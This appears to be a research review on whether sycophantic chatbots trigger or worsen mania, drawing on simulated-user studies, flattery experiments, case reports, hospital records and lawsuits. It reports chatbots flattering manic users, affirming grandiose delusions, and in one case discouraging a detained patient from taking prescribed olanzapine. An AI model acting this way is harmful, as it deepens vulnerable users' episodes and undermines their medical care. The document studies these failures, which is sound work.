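| Shen and colleagues | Psychotic symptoms, some grandiose | Single replies | GPT-4o, GPT-5 Auto, free ChatGPT |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | Delusions | 12 scripted messages | Eight, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Reese and colleagues | Delusions and hallucinations | Single replies | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 |
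| Moore and colleagues | Real delusional conversations | Single replies after a long history | Many, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 |
| Keough | Demands for praise, false claims, unethical requests | Single replies | Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 |
| Klem and Peters | Personal conflicts | Single replies | ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | Risky conversations, one with early mania | 20 exchanges | GPT-4o, GPT-5 |
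| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Mania, psychosis and three other conditions | Up to 10 exchanges | Nine, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 |

Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the users. The manic users were confident, impulsive and in a hurry, needed little sleep and had expansive goals. Each wanted one of six things from the chatbot, such as permission for a risky action, agreement that their symptoms were minor, or admiration for their state of mind. The researchers tested each of the six three times with each of nine chatbots, so 162 of the 810 conversations simulated mania. Another model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

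Concern was highest for mania and psychosis, and rose faster during the conversation for these two than for depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. The researchers think that replies that would help most people can worsen a particular symptom in a vulnerable person. For example, encouragement could help a discouraged student finish an essay, but push a manic user further into a reckless plan.

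Scores also varied widely by chatbot. Across all conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the best possible score, and GPT-5 was second at 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst average, and both Grok models did especially badly with manic users. Because Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the main test.

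The researchers told the model playing the simulated users to provoke unsafe replies, so these users were not typical of people with mania. A conversation could also end as soon as that model succeeded. Part of the rise in concern may therefore come from users who pushed harder as the conversation went on. The judge rated replies to healthy simulated users with the same six aims as less concerning. But it could see the whole conversation, so it may have rated the same encouragement as more concerning when the user had hardly slept. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of replies, they agreed only moderately with the judge, though slightly more than they agreed with one another.

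Two further experiments tested whether changing one message could alter the conversation. In one, the researchers found the first reply in a conversation to score at least seven for concern, rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much less concerning. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring mood matching, although the judge rated how concerning the reply was, not how excited it was. In the other, the researchers replaced the concerning reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later.

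## Could affirming replies act as a trigger?

Affirming replies might help bring on manic symptoms, but nobody seems to have tested this in people prone to mania. Experiments on the general public show that a short conversation with a flattering chatbot can make people surer of their opinions and think more highly of themselves. They did not test whether the extra confidence leads to bigger plans, less sleep or a lasting high mood. Heavy chatbot use may also be an early symptom of mania rather than a cause.

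### Østergaard's hypothesis

In 2025 Søren Østergaard extended his earlier warning about chatbots and delusions to mania. He had argued that a chatbot can feed a delusion by confirming a slightly odd belief, then an odder one, until the user loses touch with reality. He suggested that a chatbot could promote mania in four other ways:

- reinforcing an elated mood and high self-esteem
- keeping pace with racing thoughts and rapid talk
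- feeding hypersexuality, the heightened sexual drive that can come with mania
- costing the user sleep

Østergaard compares the combined effect to emotion contagion, in which people pick up one another's moods. This also happens between people who only exchange messages online. Excited text from a chatbot could still affect the reader, even if the chatbot has no mood of its own. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced how users rated their own mood.

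The matching may start early in a conversation. Augustin and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the model adapted its language mostly in response to the user's first message, while users adapted to the model gradually. An excited opening message might influence the model's tone for the rest of the conversation, though the analysis measured wording and not mood.

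To test his idea, Østergaard opened a new account on the free version of ChatGPT and wrote as if he were at least hypomanic. By its third reply, the chatbot was praising how well he combined work and family and asking how he would celebrate. When he jumped between subjects, it followed along and asked for his first idea. It drafted a flirtatious text to a waitress he claimed to have met at a family dinner. It also named his "astro-crypto" company and wrote a pitch for a currency whose value would follow the planets. When he stopped pretending and asked whether it could see the problem, ChatGPT described the risks accurately.

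This was one conversation, and Østergaard acknowledges that he may have led ChatGPT on to prove a point. He still thinks its replies were probably typical of what people with bipolar disorder would get. Even if he is right, no patient took part, so the role-play can't show how such replies affect anyone's mood. It also didn't test their effect on sleep, though Østergaard inferred that the conversation could have gone on all night.

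### What flattery does to people in general

In the goal dysregulation loop, a person moves towards mania when a success raises their confidence more than it justifies. Several experiments have tested whether flattering chatbots raise confidence, but they involved ordinary users and did not measure manic symptoms.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their views on gun control before and after a short discussion with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated the opinions of one group and challenged those of another. With a third group it had no special instructions, and with a fourth it talked about cats and dogs instead. The second experiment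 repeated the test with GPT-5 and other political topics.

Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. The sycophantic chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. A chatbot agreeing with someone about gun control is no evidence that the person is empathetic, so the confidence seems to have spread to something unrelated, as it did in the coin-toss experiment with students who had a history of mild manic symptoms.

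The third experiment separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts. The facts accounted for most of the change in people's views, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. An affirming reply to a business plan can both call the user brilliant and list reasons to invest. If the finding holds there, the praise would mainly keep the user happy and the reasons would do more to convince them.

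Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts rather than politics. Some participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read one reply. Others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. In both cases, the responses either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

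| Experiment | Participants | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but a change of one point on a seven-point scale is large for one conversation. People trusted replies labelled as AI less than replies they thought a human had written, yet both influenced their judgement equally. A warm style made no difference to their judgement either, which is some evidence that tone does not have a large effect. However, the researchers measured opinions about a quarrel, and tone might still affect mood.

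Because every participant received either endorsement or disapproval, the results can't separate how much endorsement raised confidence from how much disapproval lowered it. A neutral comparison condition would be hard to construct, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two sycophantic personas and an objective one. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and in 3.6% of those with the ordinary chatbot. Users rated the ordinary chatbot about as highly as the sycophantic ones. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be dangerous for someone whose mood is rising, partly because it rarely gives them reason to doubt themselves.

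One large experiment gives some reason to doubt that affirming replies act as a trigger. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested chatbot advice on 30 kinds of decision with 1,500 participants. According to the abstract, which Human Progress reprints, the chatbot flattered people and favoured arguments for the choice they already preferred, yet on average its advice moved them away from that choice. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. Even a biased adviser may mention something the person had missed, though a manic person might ignore it.

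So flattery can raise confidence in a belief or in oneself, but greater confidence doesn't always lead to more extreme choices. Most of these effects appeared within minutes, and none of the experiments tracked manic symptoms afterwards. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues describe five experiments with 3,075 people, including a three-week study. Sycophantic chatbots immediately gave users emotional support and a lift in esteem, but over time users found dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. A user who withdraws from friends for this reason has fewer people to notice that they have stopped sleeping.

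### How a compliment compares with a success

A chatbot's compliment differs from both the life events and the laboratory feedback that researchers have linked to manic symptoms or overconfidence.

| | Goal-attainment event | Laboratory success feedback | Chatbot compliment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large, such as a degree or marriage | Small, such as a fast reaction time | No real gain, but sometimes a claim of a huge one |
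| Frequency | Rare | Usually once | Up to hundreds of times a day |
| Credibility | High, because the event is real | High, because it looks like a measurement | Depends on how far the user trusts the chatbot |
| Personal relevance | High | Low | High, because it concerns the user's own ideas |
| Duration | Changes a person's life for years | One session | Seconds each, but repeatable for weeks |

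The main reason to doubt that affirming replies could act as a trigger is that praise does not change a person's circumstances the way attaining a goal does. A new graduate has a qualification, a changed daily routine and new options to pursue, whereas someone whose idea a chatbot praises has only what they had before. If small real successes have as little effect as Gerstein's results suggest, small imagined ones may have even less.

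Many users also discount the praise. Noshin and colleagues report that people on the ChatGPT forum often found flattery irritating and thought it made the chatbot less credible. In a related analysis, *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) quote a user who

had suspicions about a colleague. ChatGPT confirmed them and praised the user's bravery, but the user later realised that they had been reading too much into things. People who can step back like this are probably the least at risk, and an elated person may be less able to do so.

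A chatbot can also tell users that they have already reached their goal. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a case in which ChatGPT told a manic man that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". Ordinary requests can draw milder affirmation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) opens with a one-sentence idea for a paper, which Gemini 3 Pro called a "strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". If Johnson and Fulford are right that mania-prone people act on old ambitions once success seems possible, such replies could matter even without any real success.

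The volume of praise has no real equivalent in earlier research. The chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* average 82 messages per conversation. If half came from the chatbot, and 37.5% of those ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas, an average conversation contained about 15 such messages. The logs came from people who had reported harm, so most users will see far fewer.

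Whether the repetition matters depends on how users interpret it. Suppose someone gives their invention a 10% chance of working, and believes that a chatbot praises 90% of good ideas but only 30% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, each compliment they treat as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 90/30, or three:

odds after n compliments = (1/9) × 3ⁿ

One compliment raises the estimate from 10% to 25%, and four raise it to 90%. If the chatbot in fact praises good and bad ideas equally often, the estimate should stay at 10%. The user overestimates how selective the chatbot is and mistakes its repeated opinion for several independent ones.

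United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a more elaborate model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral. The user offers a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version for the chatbot to affirm. Such models explain rising belief but not other parts of mania, such as a reduced need for sleep, and someone can become very sure of a bad invention without having those symptoms.

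### Trigger, amplifier or symptom?

Augustin and colleagues report a distinction, made for psychosis, between chatbots as catalysts, which bring on new symptoms in healthy people, and as amplifiers, which worsen existing symptoms. The distinction is also useful for mania, where affirming replies would be a trigger if they started an episode that would not otherwise have happened then, and an amplifier if they made an already rising mood climb higher or last longer.

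A chatbot may also have no effect on a manic episode. Unusual talkativeness and increased goal-directed activity are symptoms of mania, so a person who is becoming manic would likely chat more, at odd hours and about bigger plans. They would also get more praise. Augustin and colleagues cite evidence that models agree more readily when users state beliefs with certainty and in the first person, as elated people tend to do. So even if the chatbot had no effect, we would expect a log to show chatting and then praise increasing in the weeks before a diagnosis.

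Coincidence alone would also produce many alarming cases. Augustin and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million. If 0.5% of them have bipolar disorder, as in the world population, that is about 4 million people. If one in ten of those becomes manic in a given year, 400,000 ChatGPT users would become manic each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have spent the preceding nights discussing their plans with it.

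A chatbot might instead shape what an episode is about without affecting when it starts. People with psychosis have long built radio, television and satellites into their delusions, and they could now be doing the same with chatbots. If so, the user with the water scheme would have become manic that week anyway, but might have repainted the house instead of planning to resign. The chatbot would still have done serious harm, because the loss of the job and savings would outlast the episode.

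Chatbots might also prolong episodes that began for other reasons, such as a missed dose of lithium or a long flight. Chatting could delay recovery if it keeps someone awake and full of plans, and a chatbot that treats their state as healthy could delay treatment. Here too, a simple correlation between chatbot use and episode length would mislead, because people in longer episodes have more time to chat.

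Dohnány and colleagues propose a theory they call bidirectional belief amplification, in which the user's biases and the chatbot's tendency to agree reinforce each other. They tested it with two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played a user who feared that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch, and the other played a chatbot with one of six styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, more paranoia on either side predicted more in the other side's next message, with coefficients of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

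If these coefficients represent points on the rating scale, a user message that is one point more paranoid leads to a reply that is 0.45 points more paranoid. That reply then adds 0.45 × 0.374, or about 0.17 points, to the user's next message. This increase is much smaller than the original one, so the effect would soon fade on its own. The conversation would escalate only if enough paranoia also carried over from each side's own earlier messages, or if something else increased it, such as an instruction to the chatbot to reinforce paranoia.

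The simulation involved paranoia and no human users, so it provides little direct evidence about mania. But carry-over may differ in mania-prone people. In Farmer's small experiment, the mood lift from good news lasted longer in people with bipolar disorder. If the next excited reply arrives before the last lift has faded, the lifts could accumulate.

The LessWrong model of AI psychosis treats mania as an attractor, a state that tends to sustain itself once a person is close enough to it. Its author argues that chatbots push users towards nearly all of the diagnostic symptoms. Flattery inflates self-esteem, endless replies encourage users to talk more and sleep less, and bad advice leads to risky plans. Nobody has to steer the user towards mania, and the chatbot drifts the same way because it continues the conversation in the tone the user has set. The author expects the worst outcomes mainly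 in people already on the bipolar spectrum, and thinks lost sleep is the most important factor.

The weak point in this model is that something can cause symptoms of mania without causing mania itself. Teachers talk all day and new parents sleep little, but few of them become manic. The model is most plausible for sleep loss, because some depressed patients have become manic after doctors kept them awake.

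These accounts make different predictions about timing, dose and what would happen if chatbots replied more calmly.

| Account | What changes first | Effect of more affirmation | Effect of calmer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Affirming chats, while sleep and mood are still normal | More episodes | Fewer episodes |
| Symptom | Sleep, energy or mood, followed by more chatting | None, after adjustment for mood | None |
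| Shapes content | Sleep, energy or mood, followed by beliefs that echo the chats | Firmer beliefs and riskier plans | As many episodes, with less harmful plans |
| Prolongs episodes | Sleep, energy or mood, followed by more chatting | Longer episodes | As many episodes, but shorter |
| Mutual amplification | Either side's excitement, followed by the other's | A gradual climb over many exchanges | Both sides calm down |
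| Attractor | Several pressures at once, especially lost sleep | Little until a threshold, then a rapid change | Large before the threshold, small after it |

More than one account could be true. The same chatbot might trigger hypomania in one person and merely record it in another.

### A study that could separate them

Dohnány and colleagues call for controlled, ethically approved studies with patients. Deliberately flattering people with bipolar disorder would be hard to justify, but researchers could test the effect of reducing flattery without giving any participant more praise than usual. They could recruit people with the disorder who are well, in treatment and already using a chatbot every day, then randomly give half of them a version that replies more calmly.

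For the first two months, everyone would use their normal chatbot while wearing a wrist monitor and rating their mood each day. Researchers could check copies of the chats to see whether affirmation increased before sleep shortened or only afterwards. The calmer version would be introduced next. Half of each group would also have a chatbot that closes at an agreed bedtime, which would help separate the effect of praise from the effect of lost sleep.

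Participants would give consent while well and name a clinician whom the researchers may contact. If a participant slept very little for two nights without feeling tired, that could prompt a phone call the next morning. Before anyone used the calmer version, the team could test it on simulated users like those of Weilnhammer and colleagues. One of those simulated users is a highly energised person who treats the chatbot as a "hype-partner" in ambitious plans.

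The calmer version would need careful design, because telling a chatbot to be less sycophantic might leave most of its excitement in place, and excitement is central to Østergaard's hypothesis. When Rehani and colleagues compared chatbots with high and low sycophancy, readers saw very large differences in uncritical agreement and obsequiousness (2.17 and 1.85 standard deviations) but a much smaller one in excitement (0.46). Participants might also dislike the calmer version. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, users rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. People who felt slighted could quietly return to their old chatbot, which would hide a real effect.

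The study would also have to be large. Suppose 20% of participants would normally have a hypomanic episode during the trial, and calmer replies halved this to 10%. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 people in each of two groups. To detect a fall in full mania from 4% to 2%, they would need over 1,100 in each. A first trial would probably have to rely on sleep, activity and symptom scores, so it could show that affirming replies push people towards mania without showing that they cause full episodes.

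## What do patient cases and health records show?

Psychiatrists have published a few cases of people who became manic while using a chatbot heavily, and in each the chatbot encouraged the person's grandiose beliefs. But the patients had other risk factors or were at an age when mania often begins, so no case shows that a chatbot caused the episode. Searches of hospital records have found few such patients.

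### A manic episode with a transcript

The fullest account is *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, which Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin published in June 2026. It describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, liquid psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the following week he was euphoric, befriended strangers and slept a total of about five hours in six nights. He also had long, emotional conversations with GPT-4o. He described these conversations as "post-psychedelic integration", or making sense of a drug experience afterwards. He came to believe that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study it.

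He went to an emergency department with his partner and a friend, who were worried about him. Doctors noted rapid speech, racing thoughts and fixed grandiose beliefs, but no hallucinations. They prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic that also treats mania. He refused it and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act because his insight was too poor for him to make a valid decision about admission.

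The man later gave Shah and Morrin a transcript that begins after the drug use and ends while he was waiting in the emergency department. When he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, ChatGPT told him he had "a billion-pound brain". When he mentioned his insomnia, which was a warning sign, it complimented him, saying he was "just glowing from the inside out". It also suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations.

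ChatGPT's replies about mania may have been the most harmful. When the man asked what mania was, ChatGPT explained that it usually involves a loss of insight, then treated his question as a sign that he still had insight. That reasoning is unsound because insight can be partial. He recognised that he had insomnia, for example, but not that he was ill. Once he was in hospital, ChatGPT told him that other people could easily interpret such an intense experience as a mental health crisis. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine and recommended supplements.

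ChatGPT also sensibly advised him not to leave his job without a plan, to get enough sleep, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had changed. A chatbot can therefore urge caution about a person's plans while inflating the beliefs behind them. ChatGPT would have scored well on a safety test that checked only whether it had warned him against resigning.

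Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot. The man had also lost a lot of sleep, had gambling debts, and was under stress at work. The evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment is stronger, because he cited its advice when he refused the olanzapine and the transcript contains that advice. But he might have refused it anyway, since a manic person who feels wonderful sees little reason to take an antipsychotic.

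### The "no ChatGPT" care plan

Ward staff gave the man a care plan for his devices that included the words "no ChatGPT". They treated the restriction like other ways of calming a patient's surroundings, such as reducing harsh noise and light. The restriction limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. Shah and Morrin argue that this was justified because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about chatbot use, and because staff set a time limit and kept the restriction under review.

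Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had weakened. He had also stopped taking recreational drugs and started olanzapine, so his recovery doesn't show whether the restriction helped. When he went home, the restriction stayed in his care plan with his consent. He now described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis" and could see that the chatbot had amplified his ideas.

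He then spent six weeks in a private hospital. He arrived hypomanic and stopped taking olanzapine, but recovered over the following weeks. Shah and Morrin could not rule out bipolar disorder without longer follow-up.

The man's own account helps explain why the chatbot influenced him so much. He had used AI at work for years and trusted it. He wrote that the conversation never ended because "the computer can always reply", and he began to ignore his family, friends and doctors. He also gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or another health professional. Although this was only one reply, it suggests that another product might have responded differently.

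### A first episode without drugs

The chatbot is a more plausible cause when the patient has taken no drugs. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then asked it for self-development advice and confided in it about deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from the US tariffs of April 2025 by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

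As his behaviour became more erratic, he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward, where staff gave him sedatives against his will. The mania and delusions faded gradually after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

Drug use doesn't explain this case and an inherited risk is less likely, but other explanations remain. The man was at an age when bipolar disorder often begins, and he was working towards an important goal. His mood may also have started to rise before his chatbot use did, which would make the heavy use an early symptom. Seven healthy months are encouraging, but people with bipolar disorder often go longer than that between manic episodes. If he has another episode without using a chatbot, ChatGPT will seem a less likely cause of the first.

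Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, but they do not draw the same conclusion about mania. It is easier to see how repeated agreement could strengthen a belief about the stock market than how it could start weeks of abnormally high energy.

### Cases that involve lost sleep

In two other cases, lost sleep is at least as plausible a cause as the chatbot's replies. Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old medical professional who first used GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She spent another sleepless night asking it to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but also told her she was not crazy. Hours later she entered hospital with rapid speech, racing thoughts and the belief that she could communicate with him. She was taking methylphenidate,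 a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and venlafaxine for depression. Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or manic psychosis.

Her second episode is more informative than her first. After she went home, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, now running on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she slept little while travelling by air and her delusions returned, largely without encouragement from the chatbot. She had also been short of sleep and taking both medicines in the first episode, when the chatbot encouraged her much more. This suggests that the chatbot's encouragement was not essential, at least for the relapse. But she was still using ChatGPT heavily, and stopping the antipsychotic may also have contributed.

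*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the youngest patient, a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, cold symptoms and bizarre behaviour. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her phone contained thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up "for 5 hours speaking to it". Her manic symptoms disappeared within three weeks of treatment at home, but about two months after the hospital visit she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

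In this case, the heavy chatbot use clearly began well before the girl reached hospital, but a mood episode can also build up over weeks. She also had a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, and she regularly drank strong energy drinks. The chatbot may have contributed mainly by keeping her awake, regardless of what it told her about her powers.

### What individual cases leave out

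Doctors are more likely to publish a case if the chatbot's replies were striking. If a chatbot told a manic person to call their psychiatrist and go to bed, doctors would have little reason to publish the case, and a person who followed that advice might never reach hospital. Published cases therefore show what can happen, but not how often chatbots make mania worse or how often they help.

They also have no comparison group. Suppose researchers found that 30% of newly manic patients had used a chatbot heavily in the month before they became ill. If 30% of healthy people of the same age also did so, the finding would mean nothing. If only 10% did, the patients' odds of heavy use would be almost four times as high:

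(30/70) ÷ (10/90) ≈ 3.9

Because heavy use can also be an early symptom, researchers would still need to know when each patient's sleep and energy first changed.

Drugs and medicines add to the uncertainty. Psilocybin, cocaine and prescribed stimulants can all affect mood or sleep, and some antidepressants may bring on mania in people prone to it. If someone becomes manic after taking a stimulant, staying up all night and talking to a chatbot, that case alone cannot show which of these contributed.

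Transcripts help, but they are often incomplete. Shah and Morrin's patient may have asked ChatGPT to be supportive in another chat that the doctors never saw. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that psychiatrists at the University of California San Francisco hope to learn from chat logs how AI psychosis develops. For mania, the logs would be more useful if one team dated the first symptoms from interviews and sleep data while another, working separately, dated the first strongly affirming replies. Otherwise, a reader who knows the outcome may see signs of mania or flattery from the start of the log.

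*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use language models, similarly concludes that existing reports can suggest mechanisms, such as sycophantic replies reinforcing a delusion, but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

### Records from Denmark

Hospital records cover far more people than case reports do, including patients whose cases were not unusual enough to publish. In a study summarised in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard's group searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. The records contained more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025. Only 126 patients had a note containing one of these terms. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of those patients.

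Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of the 38 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. Mania, hypomania and mixed states, in which manic and depressive symptoms occur together, accounted for fewer than five patients in total. The researchers couldn't give the exact number because it might have identified someone.

Some press reports made mania sound much more common. Fortune (2026) reported that "a very high percentage" of cases showed chatbots reinforcing delusional thinking and manic episodes. Digital Watch's headline, *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania*, gave the two problems equal weight. Aarhus University's own announcement was more careful. It described the harm as mainly worsened delusions, mentioned only a "potential worsening of mania", and left mania out of its list of the most common problems.

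The Danish figures may understate the problem. The researchers classified each patient by their main symptom, so they may have counted a manic patient with grandiose delusions under delusions. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or a rival product. Østergaard believes the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". The number of relevant notes rose over time, but he attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff.

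The study may also overstate the harm. A patient could count as possibly harmed if a chatbot was only the subject of a delusion. The notes can't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. Another 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

### Records from Vanderbilt

A larger American search also found few cases, most of them in people having their first episode of psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, by Zachary Bergson and colleagues, used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then kept the 73 patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to their chatbot use. Another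 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 people received mental health care at Vanderbilt during the study, so the 28 cases amount to 0.013%. In the Danish study, the 11 patients with delusions make up 0.020%. These rates are low partly because cases counted only if staff had written about the patient's AI use.

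Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 60.7% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences and turn to a chatbot to explain them. Age could also explain part of the difference, because people in their first episode tend to be younger and may use chatbots more.

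The raters also judged that AI had amplified existing symptoms in 64.3% of the AI psychosis cases and was the object of the person's delusions in a further 21%. It rarely seemed to have triggered new symptoms. The raters inferred these roles from notes that staff had written for other purposes, and they used a scale that has not been validated for clinical use. If a patient's first symptoms were too slight to record, raters could conclude that AI had triggered an illness it had only amplified. They could make the opposite mistake if staff assumed that the illness had begun before the chatbot use.

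Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. The time after the release made up about 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. But ChatGPT also gained many users during those years, and clinicians heard more about AI psychosis, so cases would probably have increased even if the model had not been sycophantic.

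The Vanderbilt study provides little evidence about mania specifically. The 28 could include someone who was manic with psychotic symptoms, but the search excluded people whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. It would therefore have missed a patient who was sleepless and overspending but had no delusions, as well as most people with hypomania.

### Lawsuits that allege mania

Court complaints contain more detail about individual conversations than hospital records do, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which details to include. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar I disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an American report, Lines at first asked ChatGPT mainly about strength training, nutrition and the stock market. In autumn 2024 he told it about his diagnosis and medication.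 In February 2025, during a manic episode, he argued with an airline crew, who had him removed from the plane. When he told ChatGPT about this, it allegedly described the incident as a spiritual experience and a special calling.

Lines came to believe he was Jesus, and later that ChatGPT was Jesus or God. He told the chatbot he feared he was delusional, but it persisted, according to the logs described in Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). In some chats it advised him to seek professional help. By then he was using it almost constantly and losing sleep. He attempted suicide, and a team sent to check on him found him in time. *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the chatbot lost the ability to tell "a user in crisis from a narrative to be extended".

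By this account, Lines was already manic when the religious conversations began, so his complaint is stronger support for the claim that ChatGPT worsened or prolonged an episode than that it started one. It also suggests that telling a chatbot about a bipolar diagnosis may not be enough to make it cautious.

Jacob Irwin's lawsuit makes a stronger claim about the cause. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) describes Irwin as an autistic man from Wisconsin who was 30 when he sued and had no earlier diagnosis of mental illness. He used ChatGPT mostly for his cybersecurity job, then began discussing an amateur theory of faster-than-light travel with it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had made a real discovery and, when his mother became worried, told him that he was fine and that she couldn't understand him. He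 spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025, and lost his job and home.

Irwin went from using ChatGPT 10 to 15 times a day to sending more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes even if he never slept. That pace suggests an extreme state but doesn't show what caused it, since a manic person might write that much to anyone who kept answering. Irwin offers a plausible link between praise and lost sleep. He told ABC News that he had felt he was the only person who could prevent a catastrophe, and asked whether anyone in that position would let themselves sleep.

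The complaint also quotes a "self-assessment" that Irwin's mother requested from ChatGPT after reading the chats. The chatbot listed several failures, such as missing signs that he needed mental health support. This list is weak evidence of what went wrong, much weaker than the original conversations. A language model asked to explain its failures will usually produce a plausible list, and the same tendency to agree with users could lead it to accept blame.

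OpenAI called Irwin's case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was reviewing the court filings. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and direct people to real-world support. The previous month, it had announced an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI said the update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%.

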